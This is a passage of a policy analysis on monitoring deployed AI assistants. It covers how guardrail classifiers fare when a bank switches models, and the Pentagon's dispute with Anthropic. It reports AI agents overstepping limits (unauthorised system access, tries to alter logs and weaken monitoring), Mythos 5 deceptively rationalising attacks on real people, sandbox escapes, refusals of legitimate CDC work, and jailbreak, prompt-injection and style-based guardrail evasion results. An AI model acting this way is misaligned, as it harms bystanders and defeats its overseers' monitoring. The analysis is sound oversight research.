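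The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the trend. It examines how different stages of a model's development affect how well the model can reason without writing and how well it can control what it writes. The study treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without writing out their steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Developers work to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a model more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Wang, Low and colleagues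 expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

If that is right, making models better also makes them harder to monitor, even if providers don't want secrecy. draganover (2026) compiles further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

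The decline may not be inevitable. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* trains models to keep as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning. It substantially restored monitorability in the flawed models and made the behaviour of ordinary models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) treats it as an open question whether greater control over reasoning makes models harder to monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs or weaken monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent.

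Readable reasoning can still mislead a monitor. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model's reasoning often included the claim that its targets were simulated, with invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Investigators would need to see the reasoning to discover this excuse, but they might accept the excuse if they took the reasoning at face value.

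The same reasoning field can therefore be much more useful on one model than on the other, and a bank comparing A with B could not tell this from the format. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, adds that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. Switching to B could then improve the assistant's behaviour but make it harder for the monitoring firm to confirm the improvement.

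### What a common standard would leave out

A compulsory format has to be one that every provider can meet. That includes a provider that encrypts its reasoning for fear of copying and a provider whose model writes very little of it. Each will ask for the fields it cannot or will not supply to be optional, and a regulator can enforce only the compulsory ones. This is the lowest-common-denominator problem. Two records of the same lost-card request show what it could cost:

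| Field | Minimal record | Record fit for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider B, newest version | Provider B, version of 3 November 2026 |
| Request | The customer has lost a card | The same, plus the bank's instructions and the list of tools |
| Reasoning | Not included | The customer has two cards and did not say which one; 4417 is the one used most recently |
| Tool call | Block the card ending in 4417 | Block the card ending in 4417 |
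| Probability of that card number | Not included | 0.52 |
| Tool result | Not included | The bank's software blocked 4417 at 14:02 |
| Answer | The card is now blocked | The card is now blocked |

Nothing in the minimal record looks wrong, since a customer reported a lost card and the assistant blocked a card. The fuller record shows that the model guessed which card to block. If the monitor received the reasoning and the probability before the bank's software ran the call, it could hold the call and have the assistant ask which card was missing. The bank could also have built this check into its own application, which knows how many cards the customer has, but a monitoring firm that serves many deployers cannot rely on each of them to do so.

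Fuller records also help after an accident. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their examples include OpenAI's internal agents, which spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI itself and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A standard that requires few fields could weaken the bank's position, because a provider that now returns useful extra fields could drop them and remain compliant. Providers would still be free to offer more. A voluntary format can also leave useful fields optional, as Open Responses does with its reasoning field, but a mandate would give that compromise legal force.

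One remedy is a monitoring profile, an agreed list of extra fields. For each field, a provider must declare what it supplies. This would not force anyone to reveal reasoning, but buyers could compare providers and write the profile into their contracts. A declaration could also include a monitorability score, since buyers can learn little about a field's quality from its presence alone.

A stronger rule would require parity, letting the bank's monitor read whatever the provider's own safety team can read in the bank's traffic. This rule would adapt as models change, without a new standard each time, but a provider worried about copying might respond by reading less itself. If a law required only readable reasoning, a provider could comply with text that reads well but reveals little.

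More detailed records also cost more to store and put more personal data at risk. The minimal record may be enough for an assistant that only tells customers when a branch opens.

### Access without interchangeability

Some legal routes give outsiders access to AI systems without making any model easier to replace, and the simplest is to protect researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to people who test their models in good faith. Some companies' terms prohibited such research, so a researcher who found a flaw risked a ban or legal action. Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one in March 2024.

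A safe harbour takes little effort to set up and would let many more people look for problems, but it would not give them any new signals. A protected researcher who uses the public API would still see only a summary wherever the provider returns one.

The EU's code of practice goes further for the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of a model, including those with minimal safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is available. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow responsible disclosure rules, and evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days.

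The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying AI Act duties since 2 August 2026. But providers may comply by means other than the code, and those that sign it have some say over which evaluators get access. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the code turns this into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The filing helps the regulator, but the bank's monitoring firm benefits only if the provider or the AI Office publishes the result.

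Illinois requires independent third-party audits of frontier developers. MoFo's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that a developer may be able to meet this requirement by complying with a federal standard, if the state recognises that standard as at least substantially equivalent. An auditor could discover that a developer ignores its own safety procedures, which no monitor at the gateway would see.

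These three routes mostly serve evaluators and auditors. Contracts are better suited to live monitoring because they can cover a particular customer's traffic. The GSA clause already gives US agencies summaries of a system's steps and the right to run their own tests. A public buyer could also require a complete log of each request, with the exact model version, and permission to pass the log to a monitor of its choice. It could require notice before the provider removes a field.

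A government can insist on such terms because it buys so much. A medium-sized bank may have to accept the provider's standard contract unless it can credibly threaten to move to a competitor. Easier switching would strengthen that threat, but only if a competitor offers the access the bank wants.

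## Does a monitor keep working when the model behind it is replaced?

If provider B gives the bank's monitoring firm the same access that provider A did, the firm's software will run on B's answers straight away. Its verdicts may be less accurate, though, because the firm tuned its guardrail classifier on answers from other models. In published tests, changing the model barely affected some monitors' scores but cut others by more than half. The size of the drop depends on the monitor and both models, so the bank can't look it up in advance.

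### How a guardrail classifier reaches a verdict

Developers usually start from a language model and train it further on exchanges that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. In use, the classifier reads a request, the answer and a description of what the operator forbids, and then writes "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to get a score from it as well. Before writing, the classifier gives each of the two words a raw number. If u is the number for "unsafe" and s the number for "safe", then

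score = exp(u) ÷ (exp(u) + exp(s))

With u at 2 and s at 1, the score is about 0.73. The monitoring firm picks a threshold and flags every exchange that scores above it. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this exchange, but 0.8 would not. Lower thresholds catch more harm but raise more false alarms, so the firm tests several on labelled examples and keeps the one whose error rates the bank will accept.

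That choice assumes that a score means the same thing after the model is replaced. When a well-calibrated classifier reports 90% confidence, it is right nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers and found that they tended to be overconfident, by an amount that varied with the model that wrote the answers. For WildGuard, an open-source classifier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.2 percentage points on answers from a Qwen model and 37.3 on answers from a Koala model. A threshold that suits A's answers may therefore be wrong for B's. Some customers could not adjust the threshold anyway, because many commercial guardrail services, including Azure Content Safety, return a verdict without a score (*Poly-Guard*, 2025).

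Replacing the model barely affects a classifier that reads only requests, because the bank's customers write those. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested 18 guardrails on requests, reasoning and final answers, and found that 14 did best on requests. But an innocent question about a recent payment can produce an answer that reveals somebody else's balance, so the firm has to check the answers too.

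### What a different model changes

Two models can give the same harmful information in different styles. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Human labels hardly changed. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, a classifier from the HarmBench project missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made all four classifiers in the test slightly more accurate. With only 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points, so the small differences are weak evidence.

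*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found less cause for concern. It added text before or after 600 replies without changing the replies themselves. Most of the eight classifiers and other automatic judges were barely affected, and changes of tone alone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts. However, replacing the model changes the whole reply, which is a bigger change than adding text around it.

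A monitor's training data can also cause a mismatch in style. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail for specialised fields after replacing the model that wrote its training answers with a more capable one. The guardrail then did better on the paper's own specialist test but slightly worse on public tests. The paper attributes the drop to the public tests being full of older models' writing.

Refusals cause a different problem. A classifier should pass any refusal, however alarming the request. But when Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a single, harmless blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank a 63% probability of being safe after a safe request and only 16% after an unsafe one, so its score depended largely on the request. If B refuses more dangerous requests than A, such a classifier may flag many of the refusals and make B look worse even though it is more cautious.

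A monitor's accuracy can also vary with language, but not in a consistent direction. Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct (100 is perfect). On final answers in the test by Wu and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 scored 64.0 in English and 59.9 in Chinese, while the larger ShieldGemma scored 55.1 in English and 68.2 in Chinese. This could affect the bank if A always answers in English and B replies in the customer's language.

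A monitor's performance drops most when it was built for conversation but has to judge actions. *StepGuard* (2026) tested chat guardrails on records of what AI agents did with their tools. On one set of records, Qwen3-Guard had an F1 score of 7.3 and Llama Guard 3 a score of 16.4, against 69.8 for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. On another test, where they judged single steps, the same two guardrails scored 77.3 and 82.3, so the format of the record probably matters a great deal. If a bank replaces a mostly conversational model with one that makes long chains of tool calls, it should expect its monitor to have trouble, even if both models are equally safe.

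### Tests of one monitor on several models

Few studies have run the same guardrail on answers from several models, and most of those report F1 scores without the separate catch and false-alarm rates that a deployer needs. Liu and colleagues used ten open models' answers to requests designed to provoke harmful replies. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 800 answers from four commercial models and published separate results for three of them.

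| Guardrail | Study | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Liu and colleagues | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Liu and colleagues | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |
| WildGuard | Liu and colleagues | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |
| WildGuard | Li and colleagues | 53.9 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 67.3 (Grok-3) |
| OpenAI Moderation | Li and colleagues | 21.3 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 57.9 (Grok-3) |
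| Llama Guard 4 | Li and colleagues | 34.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 45.3 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |

Liu and colleagues suspect that some guardrails do poorly on unfamiliar models because they were trained on answers from only one model. WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on a more varied set of answers, and their performance generally varied less from model to model. The pattern doesn't always hold, however, as the first Llama Guard was trained on answers from Llama models and still had its worst score on Llama 2.

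Part of that may be an effect of the F1 score, which falls when harmful answers are rarer. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones scores 94 if half the answers are harmful, but only 62 if one in a hundred is. Eight of the nine guardrails had their lowest score on Llama 2, which would make sense if Llama 2 refused more often and left fewer harmful answers to find. This explanation works less well for the commercial models, because Li and colleagues kept safe and unsafe examples roughly equal for each, and OpenAI's moderation tool still did far worse on Claude's answers than on Grok's. All of these models are now old, so the same gaps may not exist between current ones.

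In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found that how easy a model is to monitor depends on the monitor. They ran five guardrails on answers from eight models, with and without background documents of the kind an assistant looks up before it replies. Adding the documents flipped about 8% of verdicts on answers, and in a sample checked by hand, 64% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Answers from the model Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips when two of the Llama Guards judged them and the most when GPT-oss-20B did. So this bank can infer little from another bank's good experience with B unless both use the same monitor.

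Research on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, has mixed results. *CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one model typically fail on other models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that detectors based on a model's internal activations kept working. Across five models, using a detector on another model's text usually changed its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one, by only 0.02 to 0.04. This is probably because the researchers ran the new text through the detector's original model, so the activations still came from the model the detector was trained on. A monitoring firm could do the same by running every answer through one open-weight model, whichever model wrote it.

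Whether a monitor keeps working may also depend on which model replaces the old one. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on mathematical answers from GPT-4o-mini worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Qwen model but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A change of subject sometimes reduces a monitor's accuracy more than a change of model does. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested software that recognises AI-written text. One detector, trained on ChatGPT's writing, reached an AUC of at least 0.976 on each of five unfamiliar models when the subject area stayed the same. In a new subject area, another detector's AUC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, close to guessing, whichever model had written the text. Detecting AI authorship is different from detecting harm, but the bank may have as much reason to worry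 about extending its assistant from lost cards to mortgage advice as about moving to B.

### What worse error rates would cost the bank

All the numbers in this example are invented. The bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With A's model, the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 999,900. With B's model, those rates change to 70% and 3%.

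| | With A's model | With B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Alarms for each harmful request caught | 112 | 430 |

Even before the change, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, which is normal when harm is rare. The bank therefore cannot simply block everything the monitor flags. If an employee needs two minutes per alarm, the change increases review time from about 336 hours to about 1,002, and the reviews find fewer harmful requests.

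The bank would notice the false alarms quickly, since the share of flagged traffic would rise from 1% to 3%. It would probably not notice the 20 additional misses, because a missed case raises no alarm. The danger is greater if both rates fall, because the monitor would raise fewer alarms after the move and the bank could easily mistake this for an improvement.

Adjusting the threshold would not restore the monitor's earlier performance in this example. Raising it would bring false alarms back to 1%, but a higher threshold only removes flags, so the monitor would catch at most 70% of the harmful requests. To catch 90% again with false alarms at 1%, the firm would have to retrain the classifier or add another one.

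### Testing the monitor again

Revalidation, testing the monitor again after the change, mostly comes down to finding enough harmful cases. The usual formula for the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected catch rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this comes to 138.3, so the firm needs about 139 labelled harmful cases. If the rate has really dropped to 70%, it needs 323 for the same precision. About 50 would usually be enough to reveal a fall as large as 20 points, but they could easily hide a smaller one.

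If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the bank would have to wait for about 1.4 million requests to collect 139 cases, and somebody would still have to find them. Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic hardly helps. After the move, roughly 970,000 unflagged requests would include 30 missed cases, so an employee who read 1,000 of those requests would have about a 3% chance of finding even one. The bank therefore has to build a test set in advance, with about 139 cases for each group it wants to measure separately. Two kinds of harm in two languages would make four groups, which would take 556 cases.

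The cases must include B's own answers, because those are what changed. This makes a safer model harder to test, since it refuses most of the harmful requests and the firm has few harmful answers to label. Wu and colleagues addressed this by also collecting answers from versions of two open-weight models that had been modified to suppress refusals. Only the provider of a commercial model could supply such a version.

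False alarms are much easier to measure, because almost any ordinary traffic will do. When the bank replays its old requests on B's model, the firm can count the flagged answers. Employees then have to work out why those answers were flagged, and the monitor may not help much. The best guardrail in the test by Wu and colleagues scored under 15 out of 100 at picking out the passages that justified its verdicts.

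The bank should not choose between A and B based on one monitor's safety ranking. The judges that Zhou and colleagues tested differed on which model was safer, and the ranking was unstable even before anyone changed the style of the replies. The monitor may raise fewer alarms for B only because it is worse at detecting problems in B's replies.

The monitor also needs to be revalidated when A releases a new version of its model, but a rule that made switching models easier would probably make switches more frequent. The US government now asks its suppliers to try to provide 30 days of early access, which would be long enough to label 139 cases if the test requests were ready beforehand.

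### Why a separate monitor may still be better

The bank would lose A's built-in filter when it moved to B, but it would keep a separate monitor. Even if that monitor becomes somewhat less accurate, it may still be better than B's filter, and it lets the bank compare alarms from before and after the move.

The replacement model may also have different blind spots. If a model fails to recognise a disguised request for help with fraud, a monitor built on the same model may well miss it too. A catch rate from a general test set can then be misleading, because the cases that matter most are those where the assistant has already failed. Replacing the assistant's model could reduce this overlap if the monitor runs on the old model, or increase it if the monitor runs on the new one.

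Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from two public rankings of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. They looked only at these questions because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. If each model picked randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time.

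The study found substantial correlation between models' errors, and more of it among more accurate models. If the same holds for judgements about safety, the benefit of using a second developer's model shrinks as models improve. That is quite uncertain, because choosing the wrong answer in an exam is different from failing to see that a message is harmful. The firm can check directly by collecting harmful answers from B's model and counting how many the monitor catches.

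A firm that serves many deployers also has more data to learn from. If 100 requests per million are harmful, ten customers the size of the bank would produce 1,000 harmful requests in the time the bank alone produces 100. If two of those customers already use B, the firm could have most of a test set for B before the bank switches to it, as long as its contracts allow it to reuse the data. The method in *CHORD* similarly trains a detector on several models, holding one back to stand in for a model the detector wasn't trained on, so that training favors signals that carry over to new models.

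A firm can't measure a monitor's catch rate using only incidents the monitor caught, because by definition it caught all of them. The firm needs cases discovered another way, such as through customer complaints. If one monitor serves ten banks, it will probably miss the same kinds of incidents at all ten.

### How guardrails raise the cost of leaving

The bank's investment in monitoring A also gives it a reason to stay with A. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of lock-in with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a deployer adapts one developer's AI model and learns how it behaves. In the second, a rival offers an alternative. The paper mentions guardrails only once, citing a survey of 100 chief information officers which reported that investments in prompts, guardrails and agents' workflows can make switching more expensive.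 But its reasoning fits guardrails well, because a threshold tuned to A's answers and a file of A's past mistakes are both worth less once the bank leaves A.

In their analysis, experience divides the cost of adapting the same model again by 1 + L, where L measures how much the deployer has learned. Public tools and documentation divide the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + P. If fees and everything else are equal, the deployer stays with the same model when L is at least P. In an extension, some of the experience also helps in adapting the rival's model, dividing that cost by a further 1 + T.

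Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adapting a model and its guardrails from scratch costs €100,000, that L is 0.5 and that P is 0.2. Continuing with A would cost about €67,000 and moving to B about €83,000. If T is 0.25, so that half of what the bank learned about A also helps with B, moving to B would cost about €67,000, the same as continuing with A.

A common interface would raise P, because the monitoring firm could reuse its software for reading requests and tool calls. It might also raise T a little, to the extent that the firm's experience is with formats. The 139 labelled answers from A would still not be evidence about B. Training the monitor on several models from the start would raise T more.

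Developers may also change their prices in response to a mandate. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, a developer that expects to keep its customers may charge little at first so that they use its model and build up experience. If a rule forces the developer to be fully open, it may be unable to keep them. In that case, it charges more from the beginning, and customers invest less in adapting the model. Society can end up worse off, though this loss can disappear when experience carries over to rivals. The result is theoretical, and the rule analyzed requires developers to publish reusable technical resources, which goes well beyond a shared format. If the result applied to the bank, the bank might spend less on adaptations such as model-specific guardrails.

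An interface rule would also affect careful and careless deployers differently. Suppose that rewriting the connection to a model costs €20,000 and revalidating the monitor costs €30,000. A common format would remove the rewriting cost, so the cost of switching would fall from €50,000 to €30,000 for a bank that revalidates and from €20,000 to nothing for one that doesn't.

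## Does easier switching move users towards less safe models?

A deployer that changes models without retesting its monitor takes little risk if the new model is as safe as the old one, but models can differ widely in safety. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

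CAISI also tested what AI agents do when an attacker has planted instructions in the material they are working on. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions. In simulations, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. The bank should probably worry more about this result than about the first one, because a fraudster who wants a model's help can download one anyway, but an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions harms the bank's own customers.

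CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a strategic rival, and one jailbreak is a narrow test. The figures show how large a gap can be, but the models are old by now and today's gap may differ. Safety can vary as much over time as between countries. AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts had found jailbreaks for every system they tested, but that one model took about 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier.

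A model can also be safer in one respect and less safe in another. In AISI's sandbox tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused most requests to escape, but when it did try, it was better than earlier models at escaping the weakest sandbox unnoticed. It therefore only makes sense to call one model less safe than another for a particular job.

### What people choose when switching is easy

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a name, so their choices give some idea of what people do when switching takes almost no effort. In December 2025, OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, published an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic. In that analysis, open-weight models had grown to about a third of use, and Chinese open-weight models had risen from about 1% of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

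Price explained little of this. Models that cost 10% less were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. This estimate comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't predict what would happen if one provider cut its price. Quality seemed to matter more, since customers who found a model that solved a problem for them tended to stay with it even after newer ones arrived. This is some evidence against the weak-model prediction, which depends on people switching often once switching is easy.

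The analysis did not measure safety, so it does not show whether customers avoided unsafe models or never considered safety. Its most relevant finding was that role-play made up about half of open-weight use, which it linked partly to looser content filters. Wanting fewer filters on fiction is very different from wanting help with a crime, but some people do seem to choose a model because it refuses less. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually keen to experiment, and a bank that negotiates a yearly contract may choose quite differently.

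### Refusals are easy to notice, and harm is not

Easier switching lets customers leave a provider whose safeguards annoy them, but it also lets them leave one whose model is dangerous. Which effect is stronger depends on what customers can see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month. Provider A's model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests and provider B's refuses 0.2%. Switching from A to B would cut the number of annoyed customers from 1,000 a month to 200, and the bank would notice the improvement within days. Now suppose that attackers hijack the assistant, on average, once in 100,000 conversations with A's model and three times with B's. In about one month in five, the bank would still see one hijacking or none with B's model, and it could easily conclude that B was better in every way.

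Providers should lose customers over some refusals. In 2025, Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A provider that fears losing customers has a good reason to make such corrections quickly.

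For switching to penalise dangerous models too, the bank would need to know how often each model causes harm in work like its own, including when someone attacks the model. It would need to know this before switching, because incidents afterwards are too rare to learn from. The figures would have to come from running the same test on the exact version of each model for sale. Someone other than the providers would have to run it, using questions the providers had not seen.

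Even buyers with perfect information about safety may choose a less safe model if the harm falls on other people. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its customers' balances, but much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops its staff from using the model to profile people who have never been its customers. A buyer may see that kind of safeguard only as a drawback, and then has more reason to switch models the better the safeguard works.

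### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about protections of this second kind. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

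In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic believed that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

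The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that both limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them nor see how the Pentagon used its model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not block anything. Leaving Anthropic therefore released the Pentagon from a promise without ending any outside monitoring by Anthropic.

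Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and that those vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Any customer that can leave its provider has this bargaining power. The Pentagon used it to demand fewer limits, although the bank might use it to demand readable reasoning from its provider.

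Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise sensitive government systems. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

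The Pentagon's case is stronger than the insults in the announcements suggest. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Nobody planning a military operation would want to depend on that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Letting one company write rules for the armed forces also raises a democratic objection. Having several interchangeable suppliers would meet that objection, but it would also make it harder for any one of them to insist on a limit that the law should contain but doesn't.

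It is less clear how much freedom the Pentagon gained. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added guardrails on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. One of the limits partly came back because people outside the contract could see what it allowed. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's later deals with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

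None of this means that OpenAI's or Google's models are less safe than Claude. The Pentagon switched models to get different terms, and published accounts of the switch don't compare how often the models make dangerous mistakes.

### Why replacing Claude took more than six months

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours of the president's order. GSA suspended it on a shared government platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Agencies can turn a model off quickly without having a replacement ready. Health department staff were told on 2 March to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

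The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 5 March that the military had used Claude in operations against Iran even after the federal ban. That day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 17 March, its AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

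Some replacements arrived just before the deadline. On 31 August, officials announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Ten days later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) adds that work on Maven, the targeting and command system that Palantir runs for the military, had moved months earlier. By Michael's estimate, some classified work still ran on Claude after the 180 days were over.

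On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact. Palantir has a reason to describe the change as painless, because Sankar also credited the ability to switch models with driving the company's commercial growth (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins doubted that the military had fully removed Claude or found an adequate substitute. But the reports they link to on the difficulty of removing it date from March, which makes them weak evidence about October.

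The delay came mainly from removing, one by one, the integrations that staff had built around Claude and from getting security approvals for its replacement, rather than from the model API. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, so a law requiring a common format would have sped up a step that was already fast.

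Some of that slowness was useful. Before a new version of Claude went into service, cloud companies and the Pentagon ran their own security tests and evaluations, without Anthropic's supervision. If the replacements went through the same process, part of the delay was spent on revalidation that a careless deployer would skip. Kahn also worried that staff who had learned Claude's typical mistakes would keep checking for those while the new model made different ones. A guardrail classifier tuned to the old model can have the same problem.

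When Michael compared the replacements in September, he said users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he gave no error rates. He also said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because the best model changes so often. That is a good argument for being able to switch, but it concerns performance rather than safety.

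Companies without the Pentagon's approval process moved faster. An investor said in early March that ten defence start-ups in its portfolio had stopped relying on Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These companies switched because they were afraid of losing their largest customer, which had decided which model was acceptable, and not to escape safeguards that annoyed them.

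### How two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth's designation relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It won one case and lost the other.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Conduct that could disrupt or manipulate a system, whatever the motive |
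| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down that designation, the ban on contractors and several agencies' orders | Left the other designation in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its authority under the statute. The government had originally claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

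The D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear challenges under the other law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that whether a company is a supply-chain risk depends on what it does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the definition to cover only deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that openly negotiated contract terms could now make any technology supplier a security risk.

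Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That concern seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening, as happened at the public health agency. Testing before deployment is the obvious way to find such refusals, and the Pentagon already tested models this way.

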